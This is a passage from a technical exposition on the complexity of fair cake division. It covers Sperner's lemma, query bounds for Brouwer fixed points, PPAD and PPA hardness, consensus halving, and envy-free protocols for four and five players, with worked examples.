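A route that enters through an outer door and keeps going through doors cannot branch or return to an earlier room, because no room has more than two doors. It ends either in a room with all three labels or at another outer door. Routes that end at another outer door pair up those doors. Since the number of outer doors is odd, an odd number of them, and so at least one, must lead to a room with all three labels. Any such rooms that cannot be reached from outside are joined in pairs by other routes, so the total is odd. The same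 argument works in higher dimensions by induction.

### Envy-free cuts as points of a triangle

Forest Simmons used Sperner's lemma to prove that a connected envy-free division exists, and Su published the argument. For three players, the lengths of the pieces are three non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The possible divisions therefore form a triangle. At each corner, one piece is the whole cake, and along each side, one piece is empty.

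The proof divides this triangle into small triangles and assigns each vertex to a player, so that every small triangle has one vertex for each player. Each vertex represents a pair of cuts and is labelled with the number of the piece its player prefers for those cuts. Hungry players never choose an empty piece, so the labels meet Sperner's conditions. Some small triangle therefore has all three labels, so the three players each prefer a different piece at three almost identical pairs of cuts.

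The table shows this triangle for Alice, Bob and Carol, with cuts at multiples of 1/6. In each cell, the letter is the owner's initial and the number is the piece they prefer, counted from the left.

| First cut | Second cut 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B3 | A3 | C2 | B3 | A2 | C2 | B2 |
| 1/6 | | C3 | B3 | A3 | C2 | B2 | A2 |
| 1/3 | | | A3 | C1 | B3 | A2 | C1 |
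| 1/2 | | | | B3 | A1 | C1 | B2 |
| 2/3 | | | | | C1 | B1 | A1 |
| 5/6 | | | | | | A1 | C1 |
| 1 | | | | | | | B1 |

A diagonal from top left to bottom right divides each block of four neighbouring cells into two small triangles, except at the slanting edge, where each block has only one triangle. Label 1 is missing from the top row because the first piece is empty there. For the same reason, label 2 is missing from the slanting edge and label 3 from the right-hand column.

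The right-hand column has three doors. The door between A2 and C1 leads through three rooms and back out through the door between C1 and B2. The door between B2 and A1 leads through two rooms to a third, which has all three labels. In that room, Bob wants the third piece when the cuts are at 1/3 and 2/3, Alice wants the second when they are at 1/3 and 5/6, and Carol wants the first when they are at 1/2 and 5/6.

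Each of these pairs of cuts gives an approximate solution, but the grid is too coarse to guarantee a close one. With cuts at 1/3 and 5/6, Bob would envy Alice by 0.28. The cuts at 1/3 and 2/3 happen to be exactly envy-free, because Alice values the three pieces equally.

On a grid with spacing 1/N, the envy is at most 4K/N if no player's density exceeds K. For these players K = 2, so guaranteeing envy of at most one millionth requires N to be eight million, which gives about 32 trillion grid points.

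To prove that an exactly envy-free division exists, Su repeats the construction on ever finer grids. Some sequence of the resulting small triangles shrinks to a single point. There are only six ways to match three players to three pieces, so one matching occurs infinitely often in this sequence. If a player prefers a piece at cuts arbitrarily close to the limit, then by continuity they find it at least as good as the others at the limit. The limit is therefore an envy-free division.

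For n players, the possible divisions form a simplex, the counterpart of a triangle in n − 1 dimensions. The only new difficulty is assigning the owners. Su repeatedly divides each cell at the centres of its faces, which produces long, thin cells and converges slowly. *On the Complexity of Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Deng, Qi and Saberi, 2009) uses a more regular grid, in which moving one cut at a time by one grid step can reach all n vertices of any cell. Each move changes the sum of the cut positions, in grid steps, by one, so assigning owners by the remainder when this sum is divided by n gives each vertex of a cell a different owner, as in the table.

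The proof does not use additivity. A player's preference for a piece may depend on the whole division, including where the cuts between other pieces lie, as long as the player is hungry and the preferences are continuous. Some of the hardness results below depend on this generality.

### What replaces the two signs

Bisection works on a line because opposite signs at two points guarantee a zero between them. The corresponding test for a square requires checking the whole boundary. As x travels once around the boundary, the arrow F(x) − x may turn. The winding number is the number of complete counterclockwise turns minus the number of complete clockwise turns. If it is not zero, F has a fixed point inside the square.

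This gives a proof of Brouwer's theorem in two dimensions. F maps the square into itself, so the arrow cannot point left on the left side of the square, and likewise cannot point outward on any other side. The arrow therefore never points directly away from the centre on the boundary. An arrow that always pointed towards the centre would turn once during one trip around the boundary. Since F's arrow never points in the opposite direction to that one, it must turn the same number of times, so its winding number is 1.

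If a line divides the square in two, a nonzero winding number also carries over to at least one half. The trips around the two halves follow this line in opposite directions, so the turns along it cancel. The winding numbers of the halves therefore add up to that of the square, and they cannot both be zero. The search continues in a half whose winding number is not zero.

Most of the computation goes into finding out which half to keep. On an interval, this takes one evaluation at the midpoint. In a square, the search has to follow the arrow along the entire dividing line, because the arrow could make a complete turn between two widely spaced readings. If the arrow is at least ε long and changes by at most M per unit of distance, readings less than ε/M apart are close enough to detect every turn. Each line therefore takes on the order of M/ε readings.

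On a grid of N by N points, the first line takes N readings, the next takes N/2, and the whole search takes about 3N. When N is one million, the search takes about three million readings, which is far fewer than the grid's trillion points, but bisection on an interval needs only 20.

Labels have a similar index. Going clockwise around a region, count +1 whenever a 2 is followed by a 1 and −1 whenever a 1 is followed by a 2. Suppose we divide the table at the row where the first cut is at 1/2. The boundary of the upper part includes the right-hand column, read downwards as 2, 2, 1, 2, and then the dividing row, read from right to left as 2, 1, 1, 3. The column contributes 0, the row +1 and the other two sides 0, so the index is 1 and the upper part contains a small triangle with all three labels. For the lower part, the row contributes −1 and the rest of the column +1, so the index is 0. An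 index of 0 does not rule out a solution, just as two equal signs do not rule out a zero on an interval.

### How many evaluations a search needs

No method can do much better than reading complete lines. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved in *Exponential lower bounds for finding Brouwer fixed points* that any algorithm that works by evaluating the function needs, in the worst case, exponentially more steps as the number of digits of accuracy or the number of variables increases. In two dimensions, their lower bound matches the number of steps the winding-number search takes, up to a constant factor.

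Chen and Deng, in *Matching Algorithmic Bounds for Finding a Brouwer Fixed Point*, settled the question for every fixed dimension d ≥ 2. If F(x) − x changes by at most M per unit of distance, the number of evaluations needed to find a point that F moves by at most ε is

Θ((M/ε)^(d−1)).

The exponent is d − 1 because the wall that divides a d-dimensional cube has one fewer dimension than the cube. Each extra decimal digit of accuracy multiplies the number of evaluations by ten in two dimensions and by a hundred in three, but adds only three or four evaluations on an interval.

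Chen and Deng prove their lower bound with a game on a grid with m points along each side. A hider has a secret path from a known starting point, and a seeker tries to find its end by naming grid points. The hider says whether each named point is on the path and, if it is, reveals the path up to the next point. Chen and Deng turn every such path into a field of arrows whose only zero is at the end of the path. The seeker can work out the arrow at any point from at most two of the hider's answers, so a fast search for fixed points would give the seeker a fast way to win.

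The hider can delay the seeker by choosing the path during the game. The hider keeps the path in one layer of the grid until the seeker has asked on the order of m^(d−2) questions there, then moves it to a layer that the seeker has hardly explored. On the order of m layers are available, so the seeker needs on the order of m^(d−1) questions. On a line, the hider could not route the path around a point that the seeker had asked about.

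Randomizing the search doesn't reduce the order of magnitude of the number of queries, according to a result by Chen and Teng that Chen and Deng report. A search that makes its queries in batches can finish in a logarithmic number of rounds, but only if the batches are large. *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds* (2021) gives exact exponents for a fixed number of rounds. In two dimensions, one round takes on the order of (1/ε)² queries, two rounds take (1/ε)^(4/3) and three take (1/ε)^(8/7). As rounds are added, the exponent approaches 1 but never falls below it.

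Some functions have fixed points that are much easier to find. If F brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor, applying F repeatedly from any starting point leads quickly to the fixed point. The lower bounds apply to algorithms that must handle every function within the limit M.

### PPAD

These bounds apply when an algorithm can only evaluate the function. Computer scientists also study the case where the algorithm receives a formula or a short program for the function and can analyse it. The program may define labels on a grid with 2^100 points along each side, so an algorithm that reads even one complete row is too slow to be practical. A fast algorithm would run in time bounded by a power of the program's length and the number of digits.

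Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD, named for parity arguments on directed graphs, for such problems in *The Complexity of the Parity Argument* (1994). The central problem in PPAD, End-of-Line, concerns a huge network in which every node has at most one incoming link and at most one outgoing link. A short program computes the neighbours of any node. Given a starting node with no incoming link, the task is to find another node where a line starts or ends. Such a node must exist, because a line in a finite network cannot continue forever without repeating a node. Following the line from the start always works, but it may take an astronomical number of steps.

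The rooms in Su's proof form a network of this kind, with doors as links. Each link has a direction if we always keep the label 1 on the same side of us as we pass through a door.

PPAD consists of all search problems that translate efficiently into End-of-Line. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if every problem in the class translates efficiently into it, so a fast algorithm for one complete problem would give fast algorithms for the whole class. Computational versions of Brouwer's theorem and Sperner's lemma are PPAD-complete, and so is finding a Nash equilibrium. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) notes that the discrete Brouwer problem is PPAD-complete even in two dimensions, so it becomes hard as soon as there is more than one dimension.

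PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than a query bound. No fast algorithm for PPAD is known, but nobody has proved that none exists. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because a solution to any of these problems is easy to check. The query bounds do not rely on an unproven assumption, but they apply only to algorithms that treat the function as a black box. Tucker's lemma and the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, the other results used in existence proofs in fair division, give rise to problems in a similar class.

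### Cake cutting with general preferences

Deng and colleagues showed that this hardness extends to cake cutting. In their general model, players state which piece they prefer in each division, and these preferences may follow any pattern that meets the boundary conditions. For any fixed number n ≥ 3 of players, finding an ε-envy-free division into single pieces takes Θ((K/ε)^(n−2)) queries, where K limits how fast values can change. With K fixed, the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/ε for three players and 1/ε² for four. If a program computes the preferences, the problem is PPAD-complete.

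For three players, the proof of hardness places a labelled Brouwer grid in one part of the triangle of cuts and fills the rest with labels that add no solutions. All the players have the same preferences, which are given by the labels. Asking a player for their favourite piece is therefore the same as reading a label, and any envy-free division gives a solution on the grid.

These preferences are very unlike ordinary tastes. Deligkas and colleagues point out that if numerical values produced them, a piece's value would have to depend on how the rest of the cake is cut, whereas an ordinary valuation depends only on the piece's own two ends. Hollender and Rubinstein proved the problem PPAD-hard for four players with ordinary valuations, but only by letting extra cake reduce a piece's value.

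For three players, the usual reduction from End-of-Line does not seem to fit into the two-dimensional set of possible cuts. Hollender and colleagues used their problem of two crossing curves instead. They give all three players one valuation that is close to length, so the cuts must lie near 1/3 and 2/3. Small adjustments to the values encode the curves. Let (R₁, R₂) be the point on the first curve that the first cut selects, and (B₁, B₂) the point on the second curve that the second cut selects. Apart from a common scaling, the adjusted values of the three pieces are close to

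R₁ + R₂, R₁ + B₂ and B₁ + B₂.

Since the players are identical, an envy-free division must make these values equal. The first two are equal only if R₂ = B₂, and the last two only if R₁ = B₁, so the cuts reveal a crossing. This proves that the number of queries can grow like a power of 1/ε even for three players. The problem is also at least as hard as every problem in UEOPL, a subclass of PPAD for which no fast algorithms are known.

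Relaxing the fairness requirement does not necessarily make a division easier to find when valuations are this general. According to *Hardness of Approximate Sperner and Applications to Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2024), finding a division that leaves even three players without envy is PPAD-complete for any constant number of players, and the same holds for pieces made of several intervals if the number of cuts is constant.

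### Three players who always want more

Deng and colleagues also found a fast search for three players with monotone valuations, meaning that extra cake never makes a piece worse. It halves the triangle of cuts and uses the same index, but it doesn't read every label on the dividing line.

Suppose the first cut is fixed and the second moves to the right. The left-hand piece stays the same, the middle piece grows and the right-hand piece shrinks. A player who starts by preferring the right-hand piece may switch to the left-hand one and then to the middle one, but never switches back. The top row of the table, 3, 3, 2, 3, 2, 2, 2, goes from 2 back to 3 only because it combines different players' answers. Bob's are 3, 3, 2; Alice's are 3, 2; and Carol's are 2, 2.

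Each player therefore has at most two switching points on the line, and bisection finds each in O(log(K/ε)) queries. These points determine all the labels on the line, which in turn determine the index. The same method works when the second cut is fixed and the first one moves. The search alternates between the two directions, using O(log(K/ε)) lines and O(log²(K/ε)) queries in total.

On the grid with eight million steps, each line takes at most about 140 questions and the search needs about 46 lines, for a total of about 6,400 questions. Reading every label on the first few lines would take millions. The existence proof still uses Sperner's lemma, but monotonicity reduces the number of questions needed to get the information on each dividing line.

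### The same division in computability theory

There is a related gap between one dimension and two in computability theory. It concerns whether any program, however long it runs, could produce the digits of an exact solution, rather than how many queries are needed.

A computable function that changes sign on an interval always has a computable zero. If the function is zero at some rational point, that point is computable. Otherwise it is nonzero at every midpoint that bisection tests, so calculating enough digits of its value there determines the sign, and bisection can find a zero to any precision. But no single program can do this for all such functions, because no finite number of digits shows that a value is exactly zero.

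Orevkov and Baigger constructed computable functions from the square to itself that have no computable fixed point. A program can still find approximate fixed points, which are points that such a function hardly moves. Brouwer himself noticed that an approximate version of his theorem has a constructive proof.

*Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem* (Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues, 2012) compares theorems by treating each as a device that returns a solution whenever one exists. Theorem A is at least as strong as theorem B if a program that uses A's device once can always solve B's problem. In this ordering, Brouwer's theorem in one dimension is equivalent to the intermediate value theorem. In two or more dimensions, it is equivalent to Weak Kőnig's Lemma, which states that every infinite tree with at most two branches at each node contains an infinite path. This lemma is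 strictly stronger than the intermediate value theorem.

Brattka and colleagues also show that one use of the one-dimensional device cannot always solve two independent one-dimensional problems, whereas one use of the two-dimensional device can solve two independent two-dimensional problems. Limiting how fast the function changes helps only if the limit is low enough, because with a Lipschitz constant above 1, finding an exact fixed point is as hard as for continuous functions in general.

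These results do not imply the query bounds, because the bounds concern approximate solutions, which are always computable. Two and three dimensions are equally hard in computability theory, but the number of queries needed to find an approximate solution rises from about 1/ε in two dimensions to about 1/ε² in three.

### A hard theorem with easy special cases

The lower bounds for Brouwer and Sperner search come from functions and labels designed to make solutions hard to find. These bounds apply to a fair-division problem only if its valuations can encode such functions or labels. Fixed-point theorems can also prove that an equitable division exists, but when the players are hungry, a single moving-knife step finds one.

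Researchers have misjudged the difficulty of such problems more than once. In 2009 Deng and colleagues stated that Stromquist's moving knife for three players had an exponential lower bound, even with monotone valuations, but Brânzei and Nisan later found a fast simulation for additive valuations. Brânzei and Nisan also conjectured that four players who each want a single piece would need Ω(1/ε) queries, which Hollender and Rubinstein refuted with a search that takes O(log³(1/ε)) queries. For five players, the existence proof by Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues doesn't use fixed-point theorems.

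The difficulty also depends on how the algorithm receives the valuations. Suppose every player's density is constant on each of a few stretches of cake, and the algorithm has a full list of the stretches and their densities. For a fixed number of players, it can then find an exactly envy-free division in polynomial time by trying every order of the players and every choice of stretches for the cuts. Within each choice, all values depend linearly on the cut positions, so linear programming can find such a division or show that this choice contains none.

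The number of choices grows exponentially with the number of players. Kawase, Roy and Sanpui (2026), in *PPAD-Completeness of Contiguous Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Additive Valuations*, prove that the problem is PPAD-complete when the number of players is not fixed, even if every density takes only two values, one twice the other, and changes at most six times. Mackenzie and Suzuki, in *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, prove that it is PPAD-complete with additive valuations for every fixed number of players that is 13 or more. Unless PPAD has fast algorithms, the valuations in their hard cases must therefore have a more compact description than a list of the intervals on which each density is constant.

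## Perfect division among three or more players

A perfect division exists for any number of players. Austin's procedure finds one for two players, but nobody knows a moving-knife protocol that does so for three. The difficulty already appears in a simpler problem, where n players want to split the cake into two portions, each worth 1/2 to everyone. Forest Simmons and Francis Su named this problem consensus halving in 2003. For two players it is the same as perfect division.

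### Halving with the Borsuk–Ulam theorem

The sphere Sⁿ consists of all lists of n+1 real numbers whose squares add up to 1, so S¹ is a circle and S² is an ordinary sphere. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem states that if a continuous function F assigns n real numbers to each point of Sⁿ, then F(x) = F(−x) for some point x. For n = 2, it implies that at any moment some pair of opposite points on the Earth's surface have the same temperature and air pressure.

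Each point x of Sⁿ describes a way to split the cake with n cuts. As in Chèze's proof for equitable division, the squares of the point's n+1 coordinates are the lengths of the intervals from left to right. An interval goes into the plus portion if its coordinate is positive and into the minus portion if it is negative. Let F_i(x) be player i's value for the plus portion minus their value for the minus portion. This function is continuous because an interval's length is zero when its coordinate changes sign.

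Replacing x by −x keeps the cuts and swaps the portions, so F_i(−x) = −F_i(x). By the theorem, some x satisfies F(x) = F(−x). Then F(x) = −F(x), so every F_i(x) is zero and each of the n players values the two portions equally. In general, n cuts are also necessary, because if each player values only a separate stretch of cake, each stretch needs its own cut.

For one player, the sphere is a circle. Moving halfway round the circle from any point swaps the portions, so the player's difference changes sign. The intermediate value theorem therefore guarantees a point where the difference is zero, and bisection finds it.

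For two players, if Alice is hungry, the points of S² where her difference is zero form a closed curve, which reduces the search from two dimensions to one. Austin's two knives follow this curve from one division to its swapped version, so Bob's difference must be zero somewhere on the way.

### Tucker's lemma

Tucker's lemma is the discrete counterpart of the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, just as Sperner's lemma is the discrete counterpart of Brouwer's theorem. It applies to an n-dimensional grid whose points are each labelled +1, −1, +2, −2, …, +n or −n. If every pair of opposite points on the boundary has opposite labels, then two neighbouring points somewhere in the grid also have opposite labels. In one dimension, this means only that a row with +1 at one end and −1 at the other must change sign somewhere.

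Deligkas and colleagues turn halving into this form by treating each grid point as instructions for painting the cake. The coordinates x₁, …, x_n lie between −1 and 1. The whole cake starts as plus, and each coordinate x_j in turn repaints [0, |x_j|] with its own sign. For example, the point (−3/4, 1/4) puts minus on [0, 3/4] and then plus on [0, 1/4], which leaves [1/4, 3/4] as the minus portion. This is Austin's division for Alice and Bob. On the boundary of the grid, some coordinate is 1 or −1 and repaints the whole cake, hiding the original plus, so reversing all the signs swaps the portions exactly.

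The label at each point gives the number of the player who sees the largest difference in value between the two portions, and its sign shows which portion that player prefers. If two neighbouring points have labels +i and −i, player i's difference changes sign between them and must be small at both. Everyone else's difference is no larger, so either point gives an approximate halving.

The number of labels that a search must read in the worst case grows like N^(n−1), where n is the number of players and N is the number of grid points along each side. For three players whose densities never exceed 3, guaranteeing an error of one in a million requires about 36 million grid points per side, so N² is about 1.3 quadrillion.

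### More than two pieces

Jerzy Neyman proved in 1946 that n players can always divide a cake into k pieces that everyone values at exactly 1/k, but he gave no limit on the number of cuts. In 1987 Noga Alon proved that n(k−1) cuts are enough for additive valuations. Some cakes need that many, because each player may value only their own separate stretch of the cake, and each stretch then needs k−1 cuts. A perfect division has k = n, so two players may need two cuts, three may need six and ten may need 90.

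The formula for composite k follows from the formula for primes. To make six pieces, the players can first halve the cake with n cuts, then join the pieces of each half and divide each half into thirds with 2n more cuts, for a total of n + 2n + 2n = 5n. This argument fails when valuations are not additive, since a third of a half need not be worth a sixth of the whole. *Discrepancy Beyond Additive Functions with Applications to Fair Division* (2025) reports that for such valuations, the bound of n(k−1) cuts is known only when k is prime.

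### What a third player changes

When Alice keeps half the cake's value between two knives, only the left knife's position is free to vary. Bob agrees to the split when that knife is at 0.25, but Erin, whose density is 3(1−x)², agrees when it is at 0.191, so no single position suits both. Carol would agree at the same position as Bob, but only because their densities add up to twice Alice's at every point.

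Suppose the players make a third cut, so that the cuts are a < b < c and one portion consists of [0,a] and [b,c]. Alice's condition is a + c − b = 1/2, which determines c once a and b are known. This leaves a two-dimensional set of divisions, in which the players must find a point where Bob's difference and Erin's difference are both zero.

With these three players, we can still reduce the search to one number, a. For each a between 0 and 1/4, exactly one pair of later cuts satisfies both Alice and Bob, and these cuts move continuously with a.

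| First cut | Second cut | Third cut | Erin's value for [0,a] and [b,c] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.406 |
| 0.050 | 0.328 | 0.778 | 0.435 |
| 0.100 | 0.413 | 0.813 | 0.467 |
| 0.146 | 0.500 | 0.854 | 0.500 |
| 0.200 | 0.617 | 0.917 | 0.544 |
| 0.250 | 0.750 | 1 | 0.594 |

The first row is Austin's division, and the last is the same division with the portions swapped. Erin's value must therefore pass through 1/2, which it does when the cuts are at about 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854.

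This can fail when tastes are less regular. With a fixed and c determined by Alice's condition, Bob's value for the portion may rise and fall several times as b moves, so several choices of b may satisfy him. As a increases, two of these solutions can merge and disappear, as in the earlier example s³ − s = t, and the knives would then have to jump. A continuous curve of solutions may still lead from Austin's division to its swapped version, but it may double back at some points, so a has to decrease for a while. Bisection would have to jump to the middle of such a curve, and no known rule finds that point with a few queries.

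Perfect division among three players has more unknowns than halving. There are up to six cuts, and each player imposes two conditions, because the value of the third piece follows from the other two. After Alice sets two of the six cut positions to meet her own conditions, four remain for the other players' four conditions.

### Valuations that are not additive

Deligkas and colleagues worked out how the number of queries needed for halving with a fixed number of players depends on the type of valuation. In the table, L is again the limit on how fast values can change, and general valuations have to meet only this condition.

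| Players | General valuations | Monotone valuations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Θ(log(L/ε)) | O(log(L/ε)) |
| 2 | Θ(L/ε) | O(log²(L/ε)) |
| 3 | Θ((L/ε)²) | at least Ω(L/ε), at most O((L/ε)²) |
| n ≥ 3 | Θ((L/ε)^(n−1)) | at least Ω((L/ε)^(n−2)), at most O((L/ε)^(n−1)) |

With monotone valuations, the problem becomes harder when a third player is added. An extra decimal place of accuracy takes a modest number of further queries with two players, but with three it multiplies the number of queries by at least ten in the worst case. Deligkas and colleagues conjecture that the lower bounds for monotone valuations are correct up to logarithmic factors. They also show that a suitable version of Cut queries would save at most logarithmic factors.

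Two players with general valuations can run into the same difficulty that a third player causes in other cases. For a given position of the left-hand knife, Alice may accept several positions of the right-hand knife, and these may merge and disappear as the left-hand knife moves. This doesn't happen if a player with a monotone valuation moves the knives.

The lower bounds come from translating hard Borsuk–Ulam functions into valuations. The cake has n+1 stretches of equal length, and a portion's value depends only on how much of each stretch it contains. Deligkas and colleagues rescale each amount to run from −1, for none of the stretch, to 1, for all of it, so every portion corresponds to a point in a cube. With n cuts, at least one stretch remains whole, so one coordinate is 1 or −1 and the point lies on the surface of the cube, which takes the place of the sphere. The other portion corresponds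 to the opposite point. Any halving therefore gives two opposite points with equal function values.

For monotone valuations, the hardness construction places the hard function only on pieces that contain exactly half the cake's length. None of these pieces can strictly contain another, so monotonicity doesn't restrict their relative values. For shorter and longer pieces, a term that rises steeply with length keeps the valuations monotone. One player cares only about length, so the pieces in every solution must have length close to 1/2. The valuations of the other n−1 players encode the hard function. This leaves a one-dimensional problem with two players, which bisection solves, and a two-dimensional problem with three.

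### PPA

If the algorithm receives programs that compute the valuations, halving is PPA-complete for two or more players with general valuations and for three or more with monotone ones. Papadimitriou introduced the class PPA alongside PPAD. Its defining problem resembles End-of-Line, but the network's links have no direction. Given a node with exactly one link, the task is to find another such node. One must exist because the number of nodes with an odd number of links is even. Every problem in PPAD is in PPA, so a PPA-complete problem is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

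In 2018 Aris Filos-Ratsikas and Paul Goldberg proved that halving is PPA-complete for additive players when the number of players can grow. Halving was the first problem shown to be PPA-complete whose definition does not include a program. *Consensus-Halving* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) extended the result to players who each value only two blocks of cake, uniformly. Kawase and colleagues note that the problem remains PPA-complete for some constant error, so even a fixed level of accuracy can be hard to achieve for many players.

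These results for additive players depend on letting the number of players grow. Deligkas and colleagues show that linear programming finds a halving in polynomial time when the number of players is fixed and each player's density is constant on each of a few listed intervals.

### The additive case

The hard valuations for three players are far from additive. They assign values to combinations of stretches, whereas an additive player's value for a piece is the sum of the values of its parts. Additivity also improves exhaustive search. Brânzei and Nisan's general method of reassembling tiny cells finds an ε-perfect division with the minimum number of cuts in O(n³/ε) queries. For three players, the number of queries grows only in proportion to 1/ε, although the search has six dimensions.

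The known lower bound is much smaller. In an ε-perfect division, the players' values for their own pieces differ by at most 2ε, so Procaccia and Wang's lower bound for equitable division, Ω(log(1/ε)/log log(1/ε)), also applies to perfect division. For ε = 10⁻⁶, this expression is about 5 with natural logarithms, while 1/ε is a million.

Brânzei and Nisan conjecture that three players need Ω(1/ε) queries when they make only the minimum number of cuts. If this is true, exhaustive search is optimal up to a constant factor, and the simulation theorem rules out a moving-knife protocol with a constant number of steps. A much weaker lower bound would be enough to rule out such a protocol, as long as it grows faster than log(1/ε) and holds for players whose densities have positive upper and lower bounds.

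The evidence for the conjecture is mixed. The analogous conjecture for connected envy-free division among four players turned out to be false, and *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting* gives a method for that problem that uses only O(log(1/ε)) queries. However, fast methods for envy-free division among four players also exist for monotone valuations, whereas halving is hard with three monotone players. A fast method for halving among three additive players would therefore have to rely on additivity.

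More cuts make the problem easier only if their number can grow as the error shrinks. An algorithm by Alon and Graur, which Aziz adapts for exact envy-free division, splits a cake into k nearly equal parts for t additive players with O(tk log(k/ε)) cuts, where ε is the error. For three players, three parts and an error of one in a million, tk log₂(k/ε) is about 194, compared with the six cuts in Alon's theorem. *Communication Complexity of Cake Cutting* lists perfect division for three or more players among its hard problems for every bounded number of cuts, not just the minimum.

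Brams, Taylor and Zwicker asked in the 1990s whether there is a moving-knife procedure for perfect division among three or more players. As of early December 2026, no published work appears to give such a procedure or prove that none exists, and the conjecture that Ω(1/ε) queries are needed also seems to be open.

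## Envy-free single pieces for four and five players

For three players, one pass of Stromquist's sword produces an envy-free division into single pieces. For four players, no known moving-knife procedure used only three cuts. Barbanel and Brams, whose procedure makes up to five, asked whether three could be enough. Brânzei and Nisan conjectured that even an approximate division needs Ω(1/ε) queries, which would have made a moving-knife protocol unlikely.

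Hollender and Rubinstein refuted the conjecture with a method that takes O(log²(1/ε)) queries. Two papers from November 2026 then solved the problem for five players, and one of them also reduced the bound for four players to O(log(1/ε)).

### One player's rising value

Hollender and Rubinstein give one player, here Alice, a special role. She begins by cutting the cake into four pieces that she values equally. If this doesn't allow an envy-free division, at least two of the other players have the same favourite piece. The cuts then move continuously, and at every moment at least one of two conditions holds:

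- **Condition A:** Alice has three equal favourites, and the fourth piece is a favourite of at least two other players.
- **Condition B:** Alice has two equal favourites, and each of the remaining two pieces is a favourite of at least two other players.

In both cases, the others compete for cake that Alice doesn't need. The cuts move so that Alice's favourite pieces remain equally valuable to her as their value increases.

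For example, suppose Alice shares the cake with Carol, Erin and Grace, and Erin and Grace have the same tastes as Carol. The table gives each player's values for the four pieces, from left to right.

| Cuts | Alice | Carol and Grace | Erin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.250, 0.500, 0.750 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.44, 0.31, 0.19, 0.06 | 0.58, 0.30, 0.11, 0.02 |
| 0.198, 0.465, 0.733 | 0.20, 0.27, 0.27, 0.27 | 0.36, 0.36, 0.21, 0.07 | 0.48, 0.36, 0.13, 0.02 |
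| 0.163, 0.368, 0.684 | 0.16, 0.20, 0.32, 0.32 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.33, 0.22, 0.03 |

At the start, Carol, Grace and Erin all want the first piece, so condition A holds. The first piece shrinks until Carol and Grace like the second piece just as much. Three players now compete for two pieces, which is condition B. The last two pieces then grow equally by Alice's measure, while the first cut keeps Carol indifferent between the first two. When Alice's favourite pieces are worth 0.316 to her, Carol and Grace find the third piece as good as the first two. Erin takes the first piece, Carol the second, Grace the third and Alice the fourth.

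The movement can stop only at an envy-free division. Suppose condition B holds and one of the other three players counts one of Alice's favourite pieces among their own favourites. That player can take it, the other two can take one contested piece each, and Alice can take her other favourite. So if the division is not yet envy-free, all three players strictly prefer the contested pieces, and still will after a small further movement. Similarly, when condition A is about to fail, either the division is envy-free or condition B holds.

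Alice's value for her favourite pieces acts as a potential, meaning that it only rises and has an upper limit. It cannot reach 1/2, because two pieces worth 1/2 each to a hungry player would leave nothing for the other pieces. The movement must therefore end, and it ends at an envy-free division. This existence proof uses no fixed-point theorem.

The search uses bisection on the value α of Alice's favourite pieces, starting with the range from 1/4 to 1/2, rather than following the movement, which may switch between the conditions many times. For each α there are only 22 candidate divisions to check. Four are for condition A, one for each choice of contested piece, and 18 are for condition B, with six pairs of contested pieces and three choices of the player who is indifferent between them. If any candidate meets its condition, the search continues with higher values of α, and otherwise with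 lower ones.

The search ends with a division that meets one of the conditions at some α, after establishing that no division meets any of them at a slightly higher α. The movement that starts from this division must therefore end almost immediately, so an envy-free division is close by. Successive tests may find divisions on different paths, but the search still works because every path leads up to an envy-free division.

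Checking a candidate takes a fixed number of queries if the contested pieces are neighbours. If they are, say, the first and third, one of Alice's favourites lies between them. The cuts at its two ends must make it worth α to Alice and leave another player indifferent between the pieces on either side. Finding these cuts takes another bisection, so the total is O(log²(1/ε)) queries. For monotone valuations that need not be additive, the method takes O(log³(1/ε)) Eval queries.

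### The anchor cut

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues report that all attempts to extend this approach to five players fail. Their own method gives no player a special role. For n players, it prepares n−1 pieces that suit the remaining players no matter which player is left out, then searches for a player who is happy to take the rest of the cake.

The prepared pieces are robust if, whichever player leaves, the remaining n−1 players can share them without envying one another. This is unrelated to the robustness to small errors that the definition of a moving-knife protocol requires. The players may still prefer the rest of the cake to every prepared piece. Frédéric Meunier and Francis Su had already proved that robust pieces exist, but an efficient search also requires finding them and controlling how they move.

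For three players, the main cut m, called the anchor, slides from 0 to 1. Each player marks the point that they think halves [0,m], and the second cut ℓ goes at the middle mark. The prepared pieces are [0,ℓ] and [ℓ,m], and the rest is X = [m,1]. The prepared pieces are robust because, as with Stromquist's knives, the player with the middle mark accepts either one, while one of the other players accepts the left piece and the other accepts the right.

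For each position of the anchor, let

h(m) = max over players i of [V_i(X) − max(V_i([0,ℓ]), V_i([ℓ,m]))].

When m = 0, X is the whole cake and h = 1. When m = 1, X is empty and everyone values one of the prepared pieces at 1/2 or more, so h is at most −1/2. If the players are hungry, h is continuous, so by the intermediate value theorem h(m) = 0 for some m. At that m, some player finds X as good as the better of the two prepared pieces, and nobody strictly prefers X. That player takes X, and the other two can share the prepared pieces without envy.

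This is the mirror image of Stromquist's procedure. If we reflect the cake, the anchor becomes the sword, X becomes the piece to the left of the sword, and ℓ becomes the middle knife. Stromquist's sword starts with an empty piece to its left, which corresponds to m = 1, so moving his sword to the right corresponds to moving the anchor to the left.

In the running example, Carol prefers X until the anchor reaches 0.4, Alice until it reaches 2/3 and Bob until it reaches 0.756. At 0.756, h is zero and ℓ is at 0.378. The Barbanel–Brams procedure found the same cuts. Any zero of h gives an envy-free division, so h can be the trigger of a moving-knife step, and the more complicated trigger that Brânzei and Nisan constructed is unnecessary.

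### Two spare intervals for five players

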